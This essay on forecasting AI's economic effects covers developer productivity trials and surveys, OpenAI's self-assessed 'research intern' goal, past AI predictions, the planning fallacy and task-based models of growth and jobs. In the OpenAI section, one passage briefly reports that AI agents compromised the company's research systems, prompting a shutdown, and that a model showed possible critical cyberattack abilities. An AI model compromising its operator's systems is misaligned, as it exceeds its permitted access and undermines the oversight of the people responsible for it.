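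Outsiders' predictions were less accurate. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine-learning experts 38%. The machine-learning group also included academics, but its average is the closest the trial came to testing the predictions of people who build frontier models.

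Becker and colleagues looked for causes in the screen recordings and interviews. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to its code. They already knew their projects well, so the AI could add little to their knowledge, and it performed poorly on projects that averaged more than a million lines. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which could explain why the work felt faster, though the evidence for this was unclear.

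Someone starting a small new project might well have saved time with the same tools. The result also dates from early 2025, so a forecaster should not cite it as the effect of AI on programmers today. The lasting finding is that experienced people misjudged whether the tools saved them time, even after many hours of use.

### Why a second trial could not settle the question

METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

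METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. The lower pay of $50 an hour may also have made people more selective. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which made the time records less reliable.

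Developers' self-reports become harder to check as more people rely on AI, because it is harder to find a comparison group that works without it. For 2026, the evidence on individual productivity consists largely of self-reports.

### Three times as fast, but not three times as useful

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

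Both sets of answers could be true. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data in one hour instead of three has tripled her speed on that task, but she might never have built it without AI because it mattered little to the project. To forecast the pace of AI research, an economist needs the figure for value. If staff kept up their current pace for two years and only their labour limited progress, a multiplier of three would give six years' worth of progress, and one of 1.4 would give less than three.

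METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the trial, so they may have corrected their estimates for the usual bias, or corrected them too much. Their work may also differ from other people's. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, an interviewer might get better estimates by describing the trial first.

Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so this is only a hint that people remember AI tools as more helpful than they were. About 2% of the people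 METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

Anthropic (2025) has published the fullest self-report from people who build frontier models. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. They estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, which raises the same doubt about value as METR's survey. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

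The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the employee's name, so the answers were not anonymous. Anthropic acknowledged that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. As evidence from outside the survey, it cited a 67% rise in code changes completed per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its programming agent. Becker and colleagues distrust such counts because programmers who use AI may split the same work into more pieces.

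Anthropic also responded to METR's trial, suggesting that its employees had learned which tasks to hand over to AI, a skill that the trial did not take into account. But METR's programmers were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it would not help, and they still used it in most cases. Practice might have improved their choices, though METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

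### OpenAI's automated research intern

Unlike self-reports, goals cannot be tested until their deadlines. OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 is the best documented of those whose deadlines have arrived.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, introduced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). He described AI research interns that would use a significant amount of compute to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". He hoped that by March 2028 a system could carry out larger research projects autonomously, but said the dates might be "quite wrong". Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." In a written recap reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Altman added that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips.

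Neither of them said which tasks an intern would have to do, or how often it would have to succeed. Pachocki gave part of a definition in March 2026, in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), where he described a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. According to The Decoder, he also said that AI could now code, in a weekend, experiments that used to take him a week, but that he would not yet let it "design the whole thing". The September announcement also described tasks that would take a person a few days, and added that they would be well defined and that a human would direct the work.

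| What OpenAI said an intern would do | What it reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meaningfully speed up researchers (October 2025) | Faster coding, more experiments and a general impression of faster research, but no measurement of overall progress |
| Use a very large amount of compute (October 2025) | Agents running for longer than people work, and more than $600 of AI use a day by the median researcher, but no number of chips |
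| Do tasks that would take a person a few days (March 2026) | Goal met "according to our measurements", with a stated intervention rate for tasks of four to eight hours |

The figure that attracted most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated this measure of running time by adding up the hours its agents ran and counting every eight as a day. One agent running around the clock would therefore count as three workdays each day, regardless of what it accomplished. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, observed that the figure may sound like three additional researchers for every human one. The growth is still striking, since before June the agents had run for fewer hours in total than the staff worked.

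Press reports overstated the evidence. Kahn wrote that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work, but OpenAI's figure measured only how long the agents ran. Kahn also wrote that several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems. OpenAI had reported that attendance fell at several teams' sessions and that one team had stopped holding them. Forecasters who record such goals should copy the company's own words.

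OpenAI's evidence on how well the agents did bears more directly on the goal, but is harder to interpret. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out cases with uncertain outcomes. People still stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and a task of a few days is several times longer. Human interns need help too, so this does not refute the claim, but an intern's usefulness depends heavily on how many corrections they need. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown considerably.

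OpenAI reached its deadline despite the safety problems that summer. On 20 July, it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The two-week training pause also fell in this period. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and restricted it further. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59% in the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A forecaster would have been wrong to assume that pausing one model would stop the company's research.

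### When a company grades itself

Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements, because they come from private records of what its researchers asked its agents to do. OpenAI also published the full definition together with the result, so it could see how its agents performed before it settled what they had to achieve.

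Some facts count in OpenAI's favour. Pachocki had mentioned tasks lasting a few days six months earlier, so the company did not invent that standard at the last minute. It published the intervention rate even though the figure weakens its case. Altman had also warned so plainly of failure that admitting one would have harmed the company less than usual.

The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's agents had become useful in research. If they had been useless, employees would have known, and the claim would have been risky. It is much weaker evidence of how good the agents were, because the company could plausibly have declared success whether they finished 90% of multi-day tasks or 40%. A forecaster would most fairly record that OpenAI met the goal on time, by a standard it finished defining afterwards.

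The wording of the 2028 goal has already changed. In October 2025 Pachocki called it a "fully automated AI researcher". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes the company as planning to build a true automated researcher and "define what that means". By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the research "in tandem with our own researchers". In September OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision. A system could easily meet the June version of the goal but fall well short of the October 2025 one.

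These differences matter to an economist because, if human researchers remain essential, they will limit the speed of the whole process, however many agents work beside them. Someone outside the company could design the test now, for example by choosing twenty research projects that each took a human team three months and keeping them secret until OpenAI's system is given them in March 2028.

### Other dated statements about AI and work

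Other well-known predictions are easier to judge, but people often quote them without the words that came before or after.

| Speaker and date | What they said | Period ends | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong about capability |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | It is "completely obvious" that deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten | 2021 or 2026 | Wrong after five years; radiologists still widely employed after ten |
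| Kai-Fu Lee, 2017 | AI will "probably replace 50 percent of human jobs", reportedly within a decade | 2027 | Nowhere near half |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Wrong for programming in general; closer to the truth at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | 2030 | Period still running |

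Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was wrong about what machines would be able to do. But he did not expect mass unemployment even if his forecast came true. He argued that people would keep the kinds of work in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, and this argument did not depend on the date he forecast.

Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. By 2021 AI could match specialists at finding certain abnormalities on scans, but a radiologist reads many kinds of scan, advises other doctors and carries out procedures. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His prediction about the technology was too early, and his advice also treated one task as the whole job, so a country that followed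 it would have had too few radiologists.

Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, gave the 50% figure in a television interview, and the ten-year timeframe comes from the broadcaster's report of it. In a book the following year, he estimated how many jobs machines would technically be able to do, but expected actual losses to come more slowly because employers, workers and regulators take time to adjust.

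Amodei made his prediction about code at a Council on Foreign Relations event. In the same answer, he said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected this division of work to make them more productive until AI could do those things too. Readers who saw only "90 percent" could easily have concluded that he was predicting the end of the profession within months. He was 70% or 80% confident in his broader view of where AI was heading, but gave no probability for the claim about code.

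He also did not say whose code he meant, and whether the prediction came true depends on that. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code had written about 4% of code contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Other AI tools add to that, and some people use AI without recording it, but the total was very unlikely to have reached 90%. Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true within Anthropic. The company's figure in June 2026 was "more than 80%", so the prediction may have been late even there, or the company may have been counting something else.

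The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of work it does. Anthropic surveyed its staff five months after Amodei spoke, within the period he had given. Most employees still checked what Claude produced and kept the design work for themselves. An AI model could write 90% of a program's code while people spent most of their day deciding what it should write and checking whether the code worked.

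Amodei's forecast about office jobs is harder to grade. Axios interviewed him but reported the numbers in its own words, the word "could" has no probability attached, and the forecast allows one to five years. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) concluded in January 2026 that the "job apocalypse" had not arrived, but only eight months had passed, so this is weak evidence either way.

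When a prediction fails, a forecaster should find out whether the technology or its adoption fell short. Suppose a company promised an agent in 2025 that could replace half of a call centre's staff. If the agent still cannot handle the calls in 2027, the forecaster should expect the company's next system to be late as well. If it handles them perfectly but call centres have two years left on their staffing contracts, the forecaster should trust the company's technical forecasts as much as before and change only the assumed rate of adoption.

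### Predictions that were too cautious

Experts have often underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median estimate was that AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard exam for North American undergraduates. About nine years later, in November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top human score was 90.

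People who had worked on frontier models made similar mistakes. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expected faster and more dangerous progress, put the chance at 16% or more. AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result was at least twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, which is a reason to trust Yudkowsky somewhat more on this subject, though a single result cannot prove an 8% forecast wrong.

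Researchers have also underestimated progress in their own field. OpenAI's announcement suggests that most of the people Owen interviewed in 2024 were too sceptical about research agents, though how much they underestimated the agents depends on how much help the agents needed.

Two differences between mathematics and radiology may explain much of the contrast. A computer or another mathematician can check a proof, so AI systems can learn from enormous numbers of attempts. And a prediction about a proof comes true once someone has found and checked it, while AI in radiology also needs hospitals to buy it and patients to trust it. A prediction about chess made the opposite mistake. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty for one to beat the champion in a match.

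### The inside view and the planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have run late. Kahneman's favourite example was his own experience in the 1970s on a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. Each member privately wrote down how long the rest of the work would take, and the estimates ranged from about eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew of other such teams how they had done. The colleague, whose own estimate had been in the same range as the others', said that about 40% of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

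Kahneman called the team's method the inside view. The team had based its estimate on the chapters left to write and its pace so far, and had allowed no time for the illnesses, quarrels and changes of plan that it could not foresee individually. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took, which already includes such delays, even though nobody can identify them in advance.

In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students who were finishing a thesis how long they would need. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Their average estimate was only 49 days even if everything went as badly as it possibly could. About three in ten finished by the date they had predicted.

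Interviews with AI developers tend to produce inside views, because the interviewer asks about plans and the developer describes the steps. An interviewer can also ask for the outside view. Altman's remark about missed goals would be far more useful with a list showing how many of its 2024 goals OpenAI reached that year, how late it reached others, and how many it abandoned. If an engineer estimates that an accounting agent will take six months to build, the interviewer might ask how long the team's last three products took and how long the team had expected them to take.

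The outside view works only if the past projects are similar enough. Someone in 2021 who relied on AI's long history of disappointed hopes would have forecast radiology well and mathematics badly. AI developers can reasonably argue that their tools and budgets have changed so much that the projects of 2022 are a poor guide to those of 2027. But every team can find something special about its own project, including the team that wrote the textbook. A sensible compromise is to start with the record of past projects and shorten the estimate only for a difference that has already saved time, such as an agent that has halved debugging time.

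OpenAI's intern seems to be an exception, because it arrived in exactly the month the company had named. But unlike the submission of a thesis, the meaning of "research intern" was partly open until the end, so OpenAI could meet the date by adjusting what it expected of the system. A forecaster therefore learns little from a company meeting its goal exactly on time unless the company fixed the test in advance.

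### Why famous predictions are not a fair sample

The failures in a list of well-known predictions don't show that AI experts are nearly always too optimistic, because people remember predictions that were bold or embarrassingly wrong. They rarely quote modest ones, such as an engineer's prediction in 2023 that the next year's model would be somewhat better at programming.

Suppose experts make 200 predictions with dates, of which 120 come true and 80 fail. If people still quote 6 of the successes and 20 of the failures ten years later, the experts will appear to have been right 23% of the time, when they were right 60% of the time. Selection can also make a record look better than it was, because a company has reason to mention the old goals it met in its announcements and leave out the ones it missed.

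Hindsight also distorts how people judge successful predictions. Once AI can do something, people forget that it was ever in doubt, so a prediction that once sounded bold now seems obvious. Vague predictions are hard to refute because their supporters can always find an interpretation that fits what happened.

To get a fair sample, a researcher has to choose the predictions before anyone knows how they will turn out. One way is to take every statement about the future from a single occasion. In the livestream of October 2025, Pachocki also thought it possible that superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than people in many critical respects, was less than a decade away. Altman put OpenAI's financial commitments for data centres at about $1.4 trillion over many years, hoped eventually to build a gigawatt of computing capacity every week, and wanted other companies to be building widely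 on OpenAI's technology within a year. If a researcher had written these statements down that day, asked OpenAI for a probability and a test for each, and checked them at every deadline, the result would be a record of the company's judgement that wasn't selected by its critics or publicists.

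## From what developers plan to build to what the economy does

Even if an AI company builds exactly the system it planned, on time, an economist still has to work out who will use it, how much they will save, and what will happen to the people who did the work before. The best-known attempt to turn AI researchers' judgement into an economic figure was not meant to answer these questions, but many readers thought it did.

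### How 70 judgements became 47% of American jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, began by asking a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations. The group read official descriptions of each occupation and labelled it 1 if they judged that the best computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They chose only occupations they felt sure about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 occupations labelled 1, including accountants and auditors.

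Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of US workers. The model used nine ratings from a government database, for qualities such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, which the researchers expected to be hard to automate. It calculated the probability that each occupation could be automated, based on how the ratings differed between the two sets of labelled occupations. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

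To test the model, the researchers trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the rest. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it assigned the first a higher probability about 89% of the time. This is a good score, but it measures only how well the model matched the judgments of the people who chose the labels. If they mislabelled accountants, the model learned that mistake and applied it to similar occupations.

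The headline figure also depended heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculated that 64% of workers would have been at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, but only 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, because that would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. They also left out any new jobs that technology might create.

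Many people nevertheless read the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarised it as "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed" in *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022). Osborne and Frey protested in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their study "wasn't even a prediction". But they had invited the misreading by writing in the original paper that computers were likely to replace workers in the high-risk occupations "relatively soon".

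### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Critics objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people with the same job title may do different tasks. If software does four-fifths of a bookkeeper's tasks, her employer may keep her for the rest and give her more clients. Researchers at Mannheim estimated from a survey of individual workers' tasks that only 9% of US jobs were at risk. A later study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the figure for its members at 14%.

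Osborne and Frey replied that the Mannheim model also included workers' sex, education and income. By its logic, a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' work varied enough to explain the gap between 47% and 14%. Coelli and Borland distrusted the 47% estimate but did not think the 9% estimate corrected it. They traced most of the difference between the two to the survey's coarse data, which sorted workers into only 39 groups of occupations.

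ITIF pointed out that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. This refutes the popular version of the forecast, but it doesn't test the study, which didn't forecast total employment. Coelli and Borland ran a fairer test by checking whether the high-risk occupations had done worse than the others. Between 2013 and 2018, employment in them grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% elsewhere, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The exact probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, but they added no predictive power once the researchers accounted for whether an occupation was routine, a distinction economists already used. Employment in one of the high-risk occupations, personal care aide, nearly doubled.

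In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined the occupations that writers on automation most often cited as vulnerable, and found little sign that these occupations were losing jobs faster than before. The reasons it suggested were that cheaper products can attract more customers, firms can give workers new tasks, and one job title can cover very different work. For example, software that prepares tax returns may not affect accountants who do other work.

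Both studies used data from before today's AI systems, so the 2013 labels could still prove right about the technology. Coelli and Borland found it hard to see how anyone could have labelled accountants automatable, since accountants have to interpret a company's records and interview its staff. AI models can now do a good deal of that interpretation, so the machine-learning researchers may have been early rather than wrong. But even a correct label would not be enough to predict how many accountants firms will employ.

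### The share of tasks and the saving on each

To get from tasks to output, economists often use an approximation:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The share is measured by value, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs, the country can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources.

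The productivity gain from AI can be small even when many people lose their work. If AI takes over a tenth of all tasks but costs only 2% less than the people who did them, productivity rises by 0.2%, which leaves little new wealth to share with those people. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI. Trammell thought it possible but unlikely, because technology good enough to replace so many people would probably make the economy grow quickly.

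Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, published in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), comes from this approximation. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, that businesses would find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of these within ten years, and that the average saving would be about 15%. The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007,

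a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that Acemoglu's estimate effectively assumes that AI will not improve. He makes the same objection to Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's higher estimate of about 1% a year. If better systems raised the share of tasks that businesses automate from 5% to 20%, and the saving from 15% to 40%, the gain over ten years would be 8%, more than eleven times Acemoglu's figure. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption.

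Developers can help economists replace the assumption that AI won't change. They know which tasks they are training their systems to do, how often the systems fail and roughly what they cost to run. They know much less about how many businesses will switch to them. Economists can't even agree on the share of tasks that AI affects today, because measures of AI exposure give different results.

How much a business saves by using AI depends on wages as well as on the AI's price. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $40 an hour and an agent does the same work for $16, a saving of 60%. If bookkeepers who fear for their jobs lower their rate to $25, the saving falls to 36%, and fewer businesses will switch. A developer who predicted the agent's price exactly could still be wrong about the saving.

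### From a working agent to fewer bookkeepers

The accounting agent shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose American businesses spend $100 billion a year on bookkeeping, and a forecaster wants to estimate how much an agent will save them in 2030. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Step | Low case | High case | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works | 50% chance | 90% chance | Engineers and research leaders |
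| The company sells it, if it works | 60% chance | 90% chance | Executives and regulators |
| Share of bookkeeping it does, if sold | 10% | 50% | Small businesses, accountants and lenders |
| Saving on that work | 20% | 60% | Developers for the agent's price, employers for wages |
| Expected saving on all bookkeeping | 0.6% | 24.3% | |

Multiplying the four steps gives an expected saving of $600 million a year in the low case and about $24 billion in the high case. The second figure is forty times the first, although none of the individual assumptions is extreme. Even the high case is only 0.08% of output in a $30 trillion economy. These savings come from one occupation, so a forecaster who expects much larger effects has to explain how AI will spread to many others.

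Even if developers could tell the forecaster for certain that the agent would work and go on sale, the two estimates of savings would be $2 billion and $30 billion, still fifteen times apart, because the developers have not settled how many businesses will use the agent or how much those businesses will save.

The averages also don't show which outcomes are likely. In the low case, businesses have a 70% chance of saving nothing and a 30% chance of saving $2 billion, so no one should expect to see the average of $600 million. The steps also affect each other. An agent that barely passes its tests will probably win fewer customers than one that rarely makes a mistake, so the forecaster should ask businesses about an agent with a stated error rate and price.

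The effect on jobs has to be calculated separately. Suppose there are a million bookkeepers, and the agent does half of all bookkeeping, after allowing for the time people spend checking its work. If businesses want the same amount of bookkeeping as before, they need only 500,000 bookkeepers. But in the high case the average cost has fallen by 30%, and a café that used to update its books once a quarter may now do so every week. If businesses buy 40% more bookkeeping, they need 700,000 bookkeepers. If they buy twice as much, they need a million, and no jobs are lost. The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price, and Imas told Patel that economists lack data on this.

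The losses may also come slowly. According to Imas, American telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace their operators, although the technology already existed. The operators found other work, but at lower pay. A forecaster who had correctly predicted automatic exchanges might have expected a sudden rise in unemployment and missed the slow fall in wages.

### What five groups expect AI to do to growth and work

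Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast AI's capabilities and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The team contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, so those experts may have been more interested in the subject than most.

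Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years' worth of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and customer service agent, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

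Economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14% on average, and the moderate scenario 47%. Yet the median respondent in almost every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year until 2030, only slightly above official forecasts. Economists most often explained this by the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

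The table gives each group's median forecasts for around 2050. The study mostly combines company employees with policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth, all scenarios | Annual growth after rapid progress | Adults in the labour force after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
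| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the expert forecasts for rapid AI progress as growth of around 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% today to 55%. They attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. They based this on a comparison with the slow scenario, in which economists still expected participation to fall to about 59% as the population ages. The comparison gives only a rough estimate of AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too.

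Growth of 4% would be fast but not new, since the US economy grew at about that rate from 1951 to 1973. Even growth at the economists' 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than growth at their all-scenario rate of 2.5%.

AI experts expected faster growth than economists did, but a worse outcome for workers. If AI progressed rapidly, they forecast 8% unemployment in 2050 and a median household income of $95,000, compared with the economists' 6% and $100,000. They also thought workers would receive 40% of the economy's income, while economists said 45%. Both unemployment forecasts are lower than Amodei's warning of 10–20% within five years. But the survey can't show what people who build frontier models expect, because it included so few company employees and combined most of their answers with those of policy researchers.

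### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists might both expect 5% growth if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it doesn't, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might give it a 10% chance and the other 60%. Or they might agree on that likelihood but disagree about the economic effect, with one expecting rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 6%. Cunningham concluded that most disputes over AI's economic effects were about AI progress.

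Karger and colleagues used variance decomposition to split the variation in the forecasts into four parts. Each respondent had given a middle, a low and a high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each set of answers, then used the curves to work out the implied forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the four parts were as follows.

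| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to growth than about how capable it would be. The same was true of their forecasts for employment, income and wealth. In forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's economic effects accounted for 40% of the variation, and disagreement about its capabilities accounted for 0.2%. But most of the variation in every forecast came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

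Even if developers could tell interviewers for certain which scenario was coming, their answers would remove only about 5% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts. News that progress would be rapid would raise the median forecast from 2.5% to 3.3%, but it would also make economists less sure. The typical standard deviation of their forecasts would rise from 1.5 percentage points to 2.

But the result depends on the respondents' belief that even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 40%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.3 points. If it adds 15 points, their forecasts differ by 4.5 points, and their disagreement about AI becomes very important. Cunningham cites a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the economy triples in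 15 years. For someone who finds that model plausible, a developer's evidence about capability matters far more than the survey suggests.

The scenarios may also fail to describe what developers are trying to build. The rapid scenario sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. One economist may have imagined AI that just meets the minimum, and another a company running millions of copies of an automated researcher. Their growth forecasts would differ because they imagined different technology, but the researchers would count the gap as a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also combine office work with robotics, which may advance at different speeds.

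Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They concluded from respondents' written explanations that most people had understood the scenarios in similar ways, so they think differences in interpretation had only a small effect. They also accept that the survey may have missed the most extreme views in the industry, and that its charts of past growth may have kept forecasts close to historical rates.

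A future survey could write better scenarios by interviewing developers about how many copies of a system they expect to run, what an hour of its work would cost and how much supervision it would need. Economists would then forecast that system's effects. If their forecasts still varied as widely as before, the disagreement would clearly be about the economy.

### When companies automate their own research first

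The task-based approximation works poorly for automating AI research, the aim that frontier companies talk about most. Suppose AI researchers' work makes up 0.1% of the economy's costs, and automation makes it 90% cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 0.09%, about the same as for the accounting agent in the high case. But while automating accounting mostly just lowers the cost of bookkeeping, cheaper AI research could also lead to better systems for every other kind of work, and the formula leaves out that effect.

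A forecaster can account for the possibility of automated research by changing the probabilities of the earlier steps for many occupations at once. If automated research succeeds, the chance that the accounting agent works might rise from 50% to 90%, and the chances for legal and design agents might rise too. If it fails, all of these chances stay low. Forecasting each occupation separately would miss this common shock and make the total look more predictable than it is.

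The order in which developers pursue their plans also affects when the economy changes. For a year or two, a company might put its best staff and most of its chips into automating research and have little new to sell. An economist watching output and employment would see almost no effect, even though the developers were achieving what they had said they would.

The effect could stay hidden longer if companies keep these systems to themselves. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected that they would. In the bookkeeping calculation, a better research system would raise the chance that the agent works but might lower the chance that the company sells it.

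It could also reduce the saving, because a company that finds its research very valuable will charge customers more for computing power. Patel said Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. He thought this was because smarter models make computing power more valuable. An interviewer should therefore ask how a company would divide its chips between research and customers if its research agents suddenly became much better.

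### How weak links could hold back growth

Even if AI becomes far better than people at most tasks, the remaining tasks could keep growth slow. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their estimates that output will be about 4% higher by 2040 and that any explosion in growth might become noticeable only after 2100.

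Suppose a product takes ten steps, each costing the same, and the maker can't skip any of them. If AI does one step for free, the workers who did it can help with the other nine, and output rises by about 11%. Making the AI better at that step can't raise output any further. If AI does five steps, output doubles. If it does nine, output rises tenfold, but the last step still limits it. Growth therefore depends more on how much work is left than on how well AI does the work it has taken over.

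The number of transistors in the world has grown enormously, but according to research by Jones that Patel cited, the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell joked that Moore's law, the observation that computing power gets cheaper at a steady rate, could equally mean that the value of computation halves every 18 months. People had more and more computing power, but they still needed everything else.

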